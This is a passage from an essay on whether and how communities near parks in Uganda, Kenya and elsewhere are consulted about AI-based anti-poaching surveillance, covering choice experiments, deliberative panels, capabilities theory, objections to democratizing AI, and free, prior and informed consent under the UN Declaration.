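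| Wildlife-friendly businesses | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.83) | 0.35 (0.03 to 0.68) |
| More effective patrols | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.17) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.36) |
| Regulated hunting | −0.14 (−0.28 to −0.02) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.04) |

Including scouts and small businesses made a package more attractive at both parks. Money for reducing damage had a clear positive effect at Queen Elizabeth but not at Murchison Falls, where the range includes both negative and positive values. A designer who had consulted people at only one park could have misjudged what people at the other wanted.

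The coefficients do not explain this difference. People may have lost faith in such schemes after seeing them fail. U-PCLG mentions elephant trenches that only moved the problem elsewhere, and fences and hedges that nobody had the money to maintain, though it does not name the park.

Different measures within a park are harder to compare because their units differ. A village either has scouts or does not, but damage reduction was presented as a share of the revenue and patrols as a higher chance of detection. If the share enters the model as a proportion, the 1.00 at Queen Elizabeth is the effect of setting aside all the revenue. Setting aside half would add 0.50, which is less than scouts add. If the money enters the model as either present or absent, damage reduction adds more than scouts do. In either case, the table does not show that residents valued damage reduction four times as much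 as patrols.

A designer could not use these numbers in a patrol planner to weigh crop raids against snares, because nobody in the experiment chose between the two.

Residents showed some support for more effective patrols. The coefficient is small but positive at both parks, and Roe describes local support for more law enforcement as modest. Regulated hunting made packages less attractive at Murchison Falls and had no clear effect at Queen Elizabeth. A designer who inferred from the number of households hunting that they wanted a legal trade would have been wrong.

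However, Roe explains that the experiment gathered views on how well each measure would reduce wildlife crime and poverty. The choices therefore don't purely show what people want. A woman might choose patrols because she expected them to work, even though she dreaded meeting one. A hunter who would gladly buy a licence might doubt that licences would stop others from poaching.

### No way to choose neither

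The experiment did not let residents reject both packages, so it could not show who would have done so. Suppose that leaving things as they are has a value of zero. One resident values package A at 2 and package B at 1, so would welcome either. Another values A at −1 and B at −2, so would prefer that the authority leave the village alone. Both value A at 1 more than B, so the model gives each a 73% chance of choosing A, and their answers would not reveal that one of them wanted neither package.

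Adding "neither" as a third option would distinguish the two residents. In the corresponding three-option model, the first would choose "neither" about 9% of the time and the second about 67%. Some people might choose it just to avoid a difficult comparison, so the interviewer should ask anyone who chooses it why.

Leaving out the option was reasonable for this study, which aimed to predict which measures would work best. It becomes a problem only if someone cites the positive coefficient for patrols as evidence that residents have accepted them.

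### What the authority's staff wanted

Travers and colleagues also conducted scenario interviews, in which people predicted how they would respond to a measure. They could say how they would divide their working time, whether they thought the measure was fair and whether they would report illegal activity to the authority, without having to discuss their own hunting. Residents thought that scouts, small businesses and damage reduction were fairer than the existing approach, which relied mainly on law enforcement. They also predicted that these measures would lead to more legal work and more reports of crime. Such predictions are only a guide, because people can easily tell an interviewer that they would inform on a neighbour and then not do it.

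This is consistent with the Kenyan finding that heavy penalties are fair, because a penalty can suit the offence even if the authority spends too much on catching offenders and too little on helping farmers.

The wildlife authority's staff, whom the researchers consulted separately, wanted much the same things, including scouts and damage reduction, but put more emphasis on continued and better law enforcement. The authority's budget suggested different priorities. Roe cites Andy Plumptre of the Wildlife Conservation Society as saying that law enforcement took between 45% and 95% of the money for each protected area. Queen Elizabeth National Park allocated $800 to developing local businesses for 2016/17.

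A designer who inferred the staff's preferences from that budget would have overestimated how much the staff disagreed with residents. But their agreement was not enough to change how the money was allocated, and a better survey of residents would not have changed it either.

The researchers presented their results at a two-day workshop in Kampala in May 2016. Community representatives attended the first day. The second day, when the authority planned what to do, was for its staff and people from a related project. Groups from both parks independently chose to develop scout programmes. Residents' answers had helped put scouts on the agenda, but no residents were there to say what the scouts should do or whom they should answer to. In March 2017, U-PCLG reported that Queen Elizabeth still had no scout programme, and warned that scouts need continuing support beyond a single gift of raincoats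 and boots.

### Panels, opinion maps and design workshops

Surveys work best when people already have an opinion, and few residents will have one about image-recognition software they have never seen. Deliberative panels, opinion-mapping software and design workshops let people form an opinion or raise a point the organisers missed.

Organisers of a deliberative panel might draw 30 residents by lot, with quotas for women, herders and young people, and pay them for their time. Over several days, the members question rangers, designers and critics, then write recommendations. A panel suits a broad decision, such as whether to put cameras on the paths at all, because the members can hear the arguments and reject every option. Its conclusions may not match opinion in the village, though, since the other residents have not heard the same evidence. Hunters on the panel also find it difficult to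 defend their interests in front of a ranger.

Opinion-mapping software can involve many more people. In Polis, a widely used example, participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements of their own. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support in every group.

Measuring agreement across groups can reveal more than a simple majority does. Suppose 300 farmers and 100 hunters vote on two statements. For "We need more patrols", 95% of the farmers agree but only 5% of the hunters. For "Guards must not keep pictures of women", 70% of the farmers and 80% of the hunters agree. In total, 290 of the 400 people support each statement. One way to measure agreement across groups is to multiply the shares, which gives 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for patrols and 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 for the pictures. An authority that wanted to start with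 something most people in both groups could accept would start with the pictures.

A resident can also add "Take the cameras down" and see who agrees, which neither the bead exercise nor the Ugandan choice experiment allowed. But the software favours people who can read and own a phone. Its records could also endanger hunters if the authority obtained them, so the organisers would need to keep the votes anonymous and outside the authority's control.

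In a design workshop, residents and designers work on the system together. They might act out an alert with paper messages and decide who should receive each one, or mark the paths where women do not want a camera. The firewood collector's idea of a women's committee could come out of a session like this. But because everyone who attends is helping to build the system, people who want no system may stay away, and the designers may assume they are content.

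AI companies have used related methods with much larger groups. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked possible answers from its models. It compared their preferences with its written rules for how the models should behave, then adopted some changes and declined others.

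These cases show how designers can turn public opinion directly into a system's rules. The Ugandan study did not reach this step because it was not about software. However, OpenAI kept the final decision. It also asked how its models should behave, not whether it should build them, so respondents had no way to reject the models, much as in a choice experiment without a "neither" option.

### Signs that a consultation is failing

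People may stay silent because they are afraid, as the women around Corbett did. Organisers can check who speaks as well as who attends. If women raise six problems in their own focus group and none at the whole-community meeting, their silence at the meeting does not mean the problems have been solved. High attendance also shows little about what people want, especially if the organisers provide lunch, as FLoD's sample agenda suggests they do, because some may come for the meal.

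Broken cameras may be a protest, as they were around Corbett. But elephants also knock cameras over, and thieves take the batteries, so the designers should look for a pattern. If people destroy twelve of twenty cameras on village paths but only one of twenty at waterholes that thieves can reach just as easily, they probably object to being watched. The designers should find out why before they order stronger boxes. Residents can also withdraw quietly, for example by stopping reporting faults or coming to meetings.

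Another bad sign is that people's answers change when the rangers leave. Residents at Murchison Falls tell outreach rangers things that they do not tell armed ones. Someone who praises the patrols in front of a ranger and complains about them after the ranger has gone is probably more honest the second time, although people may exaggerate their complaints to an outsider who might bring compensation.

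The unmatched count technique can help here if researchers put an opinion on the list instead of an activity. Suppose 15% of residents tell an interviewer that they want the cameras removed, but the technique gives an estimate of 50%, with a margin of error of 9 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Many people are probably afraid to say what they think, and interviewing more of them in the same way would repeat the mistake. The designers would do better to ask again through interviewers who have no connection with the authority.

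## Why a community's values should count, and the objections

Suppose careful interviews establish that half of a village wants the cameras removed. The wildlife authority could accept the figure and still ask why it matters. It could argue that parliament passed the hunting ban, that elephants are in danger whatever the village thinks, and that governments don't consult lawbreakers about how to enforce the law.

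The four main arguments for giving weight to residents' values appeal to self-determination, knowledge, fairness and people's capabilities. People often conflate them, but an argument that the authority must listen to the village may not show that the village has a right to stop the project.

### Self-determination

The argument from self-determination has two premises:

1. People may govern what others do to them, unless there is a strong reason to take the decision out of their hands.
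2. Putting cameras on the paths that residents use, and sending armed rangers where a forecast points, is something that others do to them.

The authority therefore needs either the residents' agreement or a strong reason to go ahead without it.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young held a view like the first premise. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) explains that she thought a just society lets people help to determine their own actions and the conditions in which they act. Having this say matters even when the outcome is the same. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2005) imagines a woman called Natasha who wants to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, she does what she would have chosen, but they have still violated her freedom. An authority that fenced a farmer's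 field without asking would wrong the farmer in a similar way, even if she had been about to request a fence.

People do seem to care how decisions are made. Wielinga and Buijsman review studies in which people were more satisfied with a decision if they thought the procedure was fair, whether or not the decision favoured them. In one experiment, groups that could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods thought it fairer, although 80% of them changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that these groups may simply have realised the division was already the best available. The studies measure whether people feel fairly treated, and an authority could produce that feeling with a courteous meeting that changes nothing.

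A conservationist can object that a hunter who kills an elephant is acting on another creature. His right to run his own life doesn't obviously let him decide whether the elephant lives, since the animal and future generations may have claims too. A defender of the village can grant that nobody there has a right to kill elephants and still point out that the cameras photograph women collecting firewood and that rangers search and arrest people. Residents therefore have a stronger claim over how the authority protects elephants than over whether it does.

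A village is also made up of many people, so it matters whether the right belongs to each of them or to the group. If it belongs to individuals, a majority cannot accept surveillance on behalf of the woman on the path. If it belongs to the group, somebody has to explain why these people in particular should decide together. Herders who manage a common pasture through their own council have a stronger case for deciding together than the residents of a new roadside town.

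### Knowledge

Patrol records omit some of the facts that determine whether a system works and whom it harms. Designers who want to do more good than harm should consult residents, who know some of the missing facts. For example, few engineers would have guessed that a camera could make women sing more quietly in a forest with tigers.

Bondi and colleagues give the example of workshops on AI and tuberculosis in Mumbai, which some of them helped to run. Health officials, non-profits and other experts there quickly identified needs that AI researchers would have missed on their own. Bondi and colleagues don't list patients among the participants, though patients might have identified other needs.

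This is a reason to consult residents, but not necessarily to do what they want. A designer could pay the young man for what he knows about hunters' paths and then put the cameras where he did not want them. Residents can also be wrong about the facts, and a biologist usually knows more about the risk of extinction. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, addresses the concern about expertise by having residents decide the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts make the technical choices within those limits.

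That division is sensible, but the argument from knowledge does not justify it. Knowing where hunters walk does not give anyone the authority to decide what a park is for. At most, the argument supports giving villagers some influence in exchange for information, because people who cannot affect a project have little reason to tell strangers about their village.

### Fairness

When a park protects elephants, tourists, tour companies and people who like knowing that elephants exist all benefit, but the farmer next door loses her maize to the animals. If people who bear the burdens of a policy should have a say in it, and residents bear many of the burdens of conservation, then residents should have a say in conservation.

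The general principle is too broad as it stands, since it would also cover a thief who is worse off because of a good lock. But the thief loses only the chance to harm someone else, while the farmer has harmed nobody. The hunter's claim is harder to judge, because his family may have hunted before it was illegal.

Another objection is that if the authority compensated residents fully and promptly, they would no longer be worse off and could not complain of unfairness. This is a good answer in theory for lost maize, but Kenya's old compensation scheme failed most farmers, and no obvious sum would compensate the woman whose photograph the guards at Corbett passed around. Somebody also has to decide how much compensation is enough. If the authority decides that alone, residents still have no say, which the payment was supposed to make up for.

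### What a capability is

Sen first proposed the capabilities approach in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something that a person has reason to value, such as eating well or taking part in public life. A functioning is what the person actually does or is. Sen compares Gandhi on hunger strike with a famine victim. Both were undernourished, but Gandhi had the capability to eat.

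A capability also requires more than legal permission. The women around Corbett had a right to collect firewood at the edge of the forest, but they could not safely use it while rangers flew drones at them. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) makes the same point about women who have a legal right to vote but face violence if they leave the house.

Equipment alone doesn't guarantee a capability either. *The Capability Approach*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the term "conversion factors" for the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn resources into a functioning. For example, a text message about an approaching elephant doesn't help a farmer who has no signal.

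Bondi and colleagues apply these ideas to AI. Their argument has three main premises:

1. An AI project does social good only if it expands the capabilities of the people it affects, including the most vulnerable.
2. Which capabilities matter most depends on the lives that those people have reason to value.
3. The people themselves, rather than the designers, should make that judgement.

They conclude that the affected community should choose which capabilities a project aims to expand, and should later judge whether it has succeeded. Utilitarians would reject the first premise because they measure social good by total welfare. Nussbaum would not leave the choice entirely to the community.

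### The case for the greatest total benefit

Classical utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. This is attractive for a park because it counts the welfare of farmers, rangers and tourists equally. If a designer abandons a project that would help ten thousand people because fifty object, that decision also harms people, even if they never find out. Utilitarians also have reason to consult residents, since they need to know how much each person would gain or lose. Adding up welfare often favours the poor, because a given sum of money usually helps a poor household more than a rich one.

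Bondi and colleagues reject this kind of addition because a total doesn't show who gains, who loses, or whose rights a project violates. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen objects to judging actions only by their consequences, to judging consequences only by people's subjective welfare, and to adding up that welfare without regard to its distribution.

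Sen points out that women tend to live longer than men when both receive the same care, so a health service could make their lifespans more equal by treating women worse. That would be unfair even if it worked. Sen also uses this example to argue against looking only at capabilities, because they measure a person's opportunities and not whether the process was fair.

Bondi and colleagues describe a community where most people want a heavily polluting factory beside a river, but the people who live at the site would suffer badly. This is a good argument against majority voting, but utilitarians might agree with it. Suppose 100 people would each gain 1 unit of welfare from the factory and 10 people by the river would each lose 15. The factory would win the vote 100 to 10 but reduce total welfare by 50, so a utilitarian would side with the ten.

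The two theories can differ if the loss is smaller. If each of the ten loses 8 units, total welfare rises by 20 and a utilitarian would build the factory. Bondi and colleagues would still object if the pollution deprived the ten of something basic, such as their health, because they hold that nobody's basic entitlements should be treated as a means to other people's welfare.

A utilitarian can reply that this gives too much power to anyone with a complaint. If a camera on one path would save dozens of lives and slightly embarrass one walker, the walker should not be able to block the camera. Defenders of the capabilities approach can agree, because avoiding slight embarrassment is not a basic entitlement. But they then have to explain which entitlements are basic.

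### Nussbaum's list and Sen's discussion

Nussbaum provides that account in a list of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
- affiliation with other people
- living with concern for animals, plants and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

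In her view, a society is not fully just unless it secures some minimum level of each of these for every citizen. It cannot make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another.

The list would have been useful at Corbett. Bodily integrity includes safety from domestic violence, and play includes being able to laugh. A designer who worked through the ten items would have had a reason to ask, before anyone put up a camera, what the women did in the forest. The list would help less in a dispute over hunting, because a conservationist could appeal to the capability to live with concern for animals and a hunter could appeal to adequate nourishment, which is part of bodily health. Nussbaum would say that both have a claim up to the minimum, which she leaves each society to work out.

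Sen refuses to endorse a single list of capabilities. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), continuing an exchange in which Nussbaum had criticised him, he warned against building a "mausoleum" for a fixed and final list. He often uses lists for particular purposes, and helped to design the United Nations' Human Development Index, which covers very few capabilities because it had to rely on available statistics. But priorities change over time. Sen thinks India was right to concentrate on elementary education and basic health in 1947, although access to the internet has since become important there. Public debate can also reveal capabilities that theorists had overlooked, such as the freedom from fixed family roles that feminists argued for.

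Nussbaum's list is less fixed than this suggests. She calls it open-ended, has revised it, and wants each country's citizens, legislature and courts to fill in the details. The remaining disagreement is about what to say when a society leaves something out. Nussbaum thinks that girls are entitled to education even where their country denies it, and that a theory of justice has to include this entitlement.

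Nussbaum also argues that Sen cannot treat freedom in general as the goal, because some freedoms destroy others. A husband's freedom to rape his wife without punishment is an injustice in itself. Sen replied in a public discussion in 2001 that freedom is always good, although people can use it badly. Nussbaum's position is more convincing, because a guard's freedom to keep photographs of village women is not a good thing that he misuses.

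Sen, however, wants the choice to be made through public reasoning rather than left to a local vote. By public reasoning he means open, informed discussion that a claim has to survive, and he wants it to include people from elsewhere. He takes from Adam Smith the idea that we judge our own practices better if we try to see them from a distance. A foreign conservationist may therefore argue with the village about elephants. The village may also question the conservationist's assumptions, since Sen thinks rich societies need outside criticism as much as poor ones do. He adds that supposedly foreign criticism often matches the views of local dissenters, so a villager who opposes hunting need not be repeating what foreigners say.

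Public reasoning doesn't have to end in complete agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Sen would accept a range of weights where people cannot agree on one. In the earlier example of two patrol areas, area B was the better choice for anyone who thought preventing a crop raid was worth more than 0.4 of a snare. Three residents who put the figure at 0.5, 1 and 2 could all choose B while still disagreeing about the figure.

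### Letting the community decide within limits

Bondi and colleagues want community consensus to determine which capabilities matter, which puts them closer to Sen. But they would not let a majority poison the people by the river. A critic could say the community's choice then counts only when the designers approve of it.

Sen's theory has a similar difficulty. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, points out that Sen treats deliberation as valuable although no deliberation established its value. Anyone who lets a community decide has to make some assumptions in advance, if only about what counts as a fair discussion.

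Constitutions contain the same combination. Voters can choose a government, but in many countries they cannot vote to silence their neighbours. Some limits protect the decision itself, because a woman who expects to be beaten for speaking at a meeting cannot take part in it. This is a good reason to insist on free speech and physical safety, but a weaker one to insist on everything in Nussbaum's list.

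The limits also give designers more reason to turn down a project than to impose one. If the men of a village asked for cameras on the women's paths, the designers should refuse even if the men were in the majority. That doesn't mean they may install cameras against the village's wishes because they believe the women would benefit. Nussbaum makes a related distinction. She thinks her list holds for every country, but would use it mainly to persuade governments, and would accept military or economic sanctions only in response to crimes against humanity.

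Refusing a project can also harm a minority. Most households might vote against elephant alarms because the noise would disturb them, and the poorest farmers at the forest edge would then lose crops to elephants. Designers could look for a version that does not affect the objectors, such as an alert sent only to the farmers' phones.

Bondi and colleagues try to protect the worst-off through the process too. They want designers to include someone from every affected group, hold separate panels for marginalised people and give their views extra weight. They recommend discussion rather than a simple vote, with the aim of reaching an "overlapping consensus", a set of decisions that people with different values can all reasonably accept. If no such consensus is possible, they accept that the designers may have to end the project.

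### People who have learned to expect little

Sen's examples of people with adaptive preferences are a beggar, a landless labourer, an overworked servant and a subdued housewife, who "tend to come to terms with their respective predicaments". Such people may say they are content, which is a problem for any project based on what residents say. Designers might do better to measure residents' health, income and safety and ignore their opinions.

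Sen and Nussbaum both cite adaptive preferences to argue against relying on people's satisfaction, and they look at people's real options instead. But the idea is dangerous because a designer who wants to overrule a village could use it to dismiss any inconvenient answer, by saying that the residents don't know what they would want in better circumstances.

People who adapt to their circumstances usually learn to put up with things, so adaptation gives more reason to doubt their consent than their refusal. A woman who accepts the cameras because officials have never listened to her may well have adapted, while one who refuses them in front of those officials probably hasn't. But refusal can also come from adaptation, as when a hunter turns down a job scheme because he cannot imagine another way of life.

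The designers can test their suspicion by offering a real alternative and asking again. The Ugandan who told researchers that he could not stop hunting without another income does not seem to have adapted, since he knew what he lacked. Designers can adapt too. A research group that can get grants only for software may come to believe that software is what a park needs.

### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

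Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, is the best-known critic of calls for wider participation. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

- The call for participation has weak grounds, because it does not answer any real demand for legitimacy.
- It is redundant, since it overlaps with existing ways of governing AI.
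- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

He does not oppose democracy. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic than add new forms of participation.

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out Himmelreich's argument about legitimacy in more detail. Participation is expensive and slow, and may lead to worse decisions. These drawbacks can be worth accepting where an institution coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives or involves them in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks that AI meets none of these conditions by itself, and that it is coercive only in sectors that were already coercive, such as the courts.

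Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, which they regard as coercion in a broader sense. This stretches the word considerably. Anti-poaching work allows a simpler reply because the sector was coercive before it used AI. Himmelreich could answer that residents should therefore have a say over the rangers but not over their software. He would be right about the power of arrest. But if the software's forecast largely determines where the rangers go, residents with no say over the forecast would have little say over the patrols.

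The objection about resources is partly right as well. A six-hour focus group takes up most of a farmer's working day, and losing that time is hardest on the poorest. Bondi and colleagues would pay participants for their time. *The urban right to AI* recommends spending more on participation where a system carries more risk, and weighing that expense against the cost of a harmful system that people do not trust. At Corbett, that cost included the cameras that villagers burned.

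Many of Himmelreich's objections apply mainly to mass participation. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, notes that Himmelreich discusses only one meaning of "democratizing AI", the governance of AI, and only one way of achieving it. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that not everybody should be involved in everything, and propose that representative groups take part instead. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing it too early. Lin still shares some of Himmelreich's suspicion, and calls it "democracy washing" when a vague democratic label discourages people from examining what a project does.

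### Governments that already represent residents

The charge of redundancy is hardest to answer where a country has fair elections. Residents elect the parliament that passes the wildlife laws and supervises the authority. A workshop run by a foreign university has no such mandate, and its participants are accountable to nobody. *Power to the People?* (2022), which generally favours participation, also holds that democratic institutions and laws are the better way to settle some questions. The hunting ban, for example, applies to the whole country, so thirty people in a village hall should not be able to repeal it.

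But an official, not parliament, decides which path gets a camera, and the people who live beside parks are a small share of the voters to whom that official is indirectly accountable. They are even less well represented where elections are unfair or the courts are slow.

The Isiolo case in northern Kenya supports both sides. The residents won, so an existing institution did protect them. But the case took more than three years, and they won partly because nobody had consulted them properly. So the state's own institutions sometimes require the consultation that a critic calls redundant.

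### Arrow's theorem and the village vote

Even if all the residents take part, their preferences may not produce a consistent answer. Suppose three of them rank three ways to spend the same money. A farmer prefers a fence to scouts and scouts to patrols. A young man who hopes to become a scout prefers scouts to patrols and patrols to a fence. A shopkeeper who sells to tourists prefers patrols to a fence and a fence to scouts. By two votes to one, the fence beats scouts, scouts beat patrols, and patrols beat the fence, so the majority has no consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three modest conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too.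 The second is that the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. The third is that no single person's ranking may always prevail.

Whoever sets the order of voting may therefore determine the result. If the three residents first choose between the fence and scouts, the fence wins and then loses to patrols. A warden who wanted scouts could instead start with the fence against patrols, and patrols would win and then lose to scouts. Organisers should let residents agree on the order, or at least report every comparison.

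The theorem does not show that consulting a community is pointless, or that designers may do as they like. A committee of designers choosing among three options can have the same circular preferences. Many real groups don't, because one option beats each of the others. When there are only two options, such as allowing cameras on the paths or not, a majority vote gives a consistent answer, though it may still be unjust to the women who use the paths.

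Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel and whether they would change their minds after a discussion. Bondi and colleagues mention Arrow's result and add that it need not prevent anyone from designing good systems in practice. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) argues that democracy involves more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy, so a theorem about combining rankings applies to only part of it.

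### A hearing, a share or a power to stop

The knowledge argument supports a hearing, in which the designers have to listen to residents and answer them, but a hearing can achieve very little. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents on three American public systems, including a screening tool for child welfare and a police surveillance programme in Detroit. Agencies turned what people said into administrative data, such as meeting counts and coded feedback, and could absorb it without any real consequence. Oakland, the third case, was only a partial exception. If the designers want residents to share what they know, they will probably have to show that what residents told them before changed something.

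Fairness supports giving the affected community a say in the decision, and a larger say to those who lose more. A farmer who loses a harvest every year should have more influence over where the fence goes than a shopkeeper who loses nothing. But her losses do not entitle her to block a project that would help all her neighbours, especially if the authority offers her proper compensation.

Self-determination supports giving residents the power to stop what a project does directly to them, such as photographing them on their way to collect firewood. They could use that power to stop the cameras, but not to repeal the hunting ban. Under the same argument, a project may still go ahead without their agreement if there is a strong reason.

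The capabilities argument supports giving the community a share in choosing a project's aims, and giving people who would lose something basic the power to stop it. Bondi and colleagues go further and would let community representatives end the whole project, as the designers and other partners could. Their premises don't quite establish this, because they show only that a project that ignores the community's values does not count as social good, and such a project may be justified on other grounds. The designers could say that their aim is to protect elephants rather than to help the village, but they would then have to explain why the village should bear the burden.

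## Consultation, consent and refusal

Residents can make the designers explain themselves only if their objections have some effect. Suppose a wildlife authority tells a village that it plans to put cameras on twenty forest paths, and the residents refuse. The effect of their refusal depends on whether the authority was announcing a plan, asking for opinions or asking for permission.

### What happens if the village says no

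| The village is | What the authority has to do | If the village says no |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Announce the plan | The cameras go up |
| Consulted | Hear objections and answer them before deciding | The cameras may still go up, perhaps in other places |
| Asked for consent | Get agreement before starting | The authority lacks permission, so it must change the plan, drop it or find a legal ground for going ahead |
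| Given a veto | Get agreement before starting | The cameras stay in their boxes, and nobody can reverse the decision |

Withholding consent amounts to a veto only if no one can overrule the refusal. A landowner may refuse to sell a field for a new road, but in most countries the state can take it anyway and pay compensation. An adult patient's refusal of an operation is closer to a veto.

An official may call a meeting a consent process and still intend to go ahead whatever people say. Residents can check by asking, before the first meeting, what will happen if they refuse. If the official replies that the authority will take their concerns into account, the meeting is a consultation. Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969) classes both informing and consulting people as tokenism, because the officials still decide. That is a little harsh, since a court may cancel a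 project whose promoters skipped a consultation, as one did in Isiolo.

An authority can also use different levels for different parts of one system. It might announce a camera at a remote waterhole but ask for consent to put one on the path to the well.

### The conditions of consent, applied to cameras and software

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is agreement that a community gives through its own institutions, without pressure, before work starts and with full information. *FPIC in Messok Dja* (Koné and Perram, 2019) checked whether these conditions were met in a forest in the north of the Republic of Congo, where the conservation organisation WWF was supporting plans for a protected area. WWF had commissioned the review from the Forest Peoples Programme, a human rights organisation. WWF's policy was not to support protected areas without the consent of indigenous communities.

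Consent isn't free if people are afraid to refuse. Villagers near Messok Dja knew of beatings by ecoguards, the region's rangers, and associated the ecoguards with WWF. Koné and Perram doubted that any consultation could be free of intimidation in those circumstances. They met the communities without WWF staff, but some people were still suspicious because the reviewers had arrived in a WWF vehicle. The problem is worse when a wildlife authority asks about cameras, since its officers can arrest the people it asks. The authority could have an outside team ask instead, and promise in writing that a refusal will not affect jobs, patrols or payments for crop damage.

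Consent must also be requested before the decision is made. WWF began the consent process in 2017, seven years after the idea of a protected area arose. By then the government had provisionally agreed to the boundaries, and talks with the logging companies were well advanced.

It is harder to say when work on software starts. A model like PAWS is trained on patrol records that rangers made before the project began, so the designers could not have asked residents for consent before the data was collected. They can still ask before they choose what the model will predict, and again before rangers use it. The best time for the first request is probably before the grant application, because the funder's contract may fix the goal and the deadline. Asking after a pilot is too late, because by then cameras have photographed people and the designers have results to publish.

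To give informed consent, residents need to know what a system records, who sees the records, how long they are kept and what rangers do after an alert. They also need to know how many mistakes to expect. If 600 people walk past the cameras each day and the software wrongly flags 1% of them as hunters, rangers will receive six false alarms a day. A villager who hears only that the software is right 99% of the time probably won't expect that many.

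Residents also need to hear about alternatives. At Messok Dja, the discussions compared different kinds of protected area but did not properly consider having none.

Nobody can foresee every later use of a photograph. An authority could add face recognition in a software update, share its pictures with the police or let a company train a new model on them, all without touching the cameras. If residents had agreed to "conservation purposes", the authority could claim that they had agreed to most of this. A list of permitted uses that excludes everything else would protect them better. The village might agree to two years of cameras that count animals and delete pictures of people. The authority would then have to ask again before adding face recognition or sharing the data with anyone new. Somebody independent would have to inspect the software from time to time, because residents could not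 tell by looking at a camera that its software had changed.

People may later want to withdraw their consent. The authority can take down the cameras and delete the pictures, but the pictures will still affect any model trained on them unless the designers retrain it without them. Designers who can't afford to retrain should say so at the start, or keep the village's pictures out of the training data.

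The last condition concerns who speaks for the community. An authority that picks the chief most likely to agree has not consulted the community's own institutions. But those institutions may leave people out, and Koné and Perram found no evidence of measures to help women take part at Messok Dja. If a council of men approves cameras on the paths where women collect firewood, the designers still need to ask the women.

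### The UN Declaration article by article

The United Nations General Assembly (2007) adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples as a "standard of achievement". A declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, but it has practical force when a court relies on it, or when an organisation makes consent part of its own rules, as WWF did.

| Article | Subject | Role of consent |
|---|---|---|
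| 10 | Moving people off their land | Nobody may do it without consent |
| 19 | Laws and administrative measures that may affect them | The state must consult in order to obtain consent |
| 28 | Land taken or damaged without consent | People have a right to its return or to compensation |
| 29 | Hazardous materials on their land | The state must ensure that nobody stores or dumps them without consent |
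| 30 | Military activities on their land | Allowed with agreement, at the people's request, or if a relevant public interest justifies them |
| 31 | Traditional knowledge | People have a right to control it |
| 32 | Projects affecting their land or resources | The state must consult in order to obtain consent before approving them |

Cameras on indigenous land would fall under Article 32. Patrol-prediction software run at headquarters is a less obvious case, but it plausibly counts as a project affecting the land if it changes where rangers patrol and whom they stop. Article 30 could apply if soldiers joined the patrols. Article 31 covers knowledge of "the properties of fauna and flora", so indigenous hunters who explain how animals move have a claim over how designers use that knowledge, including to train a model.

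### Does consent amount to a veto?

The Declaration does not mention a veto, and lawyers disagree about whether it creates one. Those who say it does not create one note that Article 10 forbids relocation without consent, whereas Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult "in order to obtain" it. They argue that the drafters could have used the stricter wording throughout. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, wrote in 2009 that Article 19 makes consent the objective of consultation and gives no general veto. Governments also argue that a small group should not be able to block a project that a whole country needs.

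The opposing argument is that a state isn't really asking for consent if it can go ahead after every refusal, and that the word "consent" in Article 32 would then add almost nothing to "consult". The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights seems to have recognised this in its 2022 judgment for the Ogiek, a forest people in Kenya. *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority?* (Claridge, 2026) reports that the judges ordered Kenya to respect the Ogiek's right to be consulted in line with their traditions "and/or their right to give or withhold" consent. The "and/or" leaves the dispute partly open. But the order expressly covers conservation projects, so it would presumably apply to anti-poaching cameras in the Ogiek's forest.

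Anaya's own position lies between the two. He thought that the more directly and seriously a project affects a people, the stronger the presumption against going ahead without their consent. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had ruled, in a case brought by the Saramaka people of Suriname, that a state must obtain consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory. On this view a village could probably not block a microphone that listens for gibbons in uninhabited forest, but it could block a plan to move the village so that drones could flag anyone in the forest as an intruder. Cameras on everyday paths fall between these cases, and the answer would depend largely on who sees the pictures and whether people can avoid the cameras.

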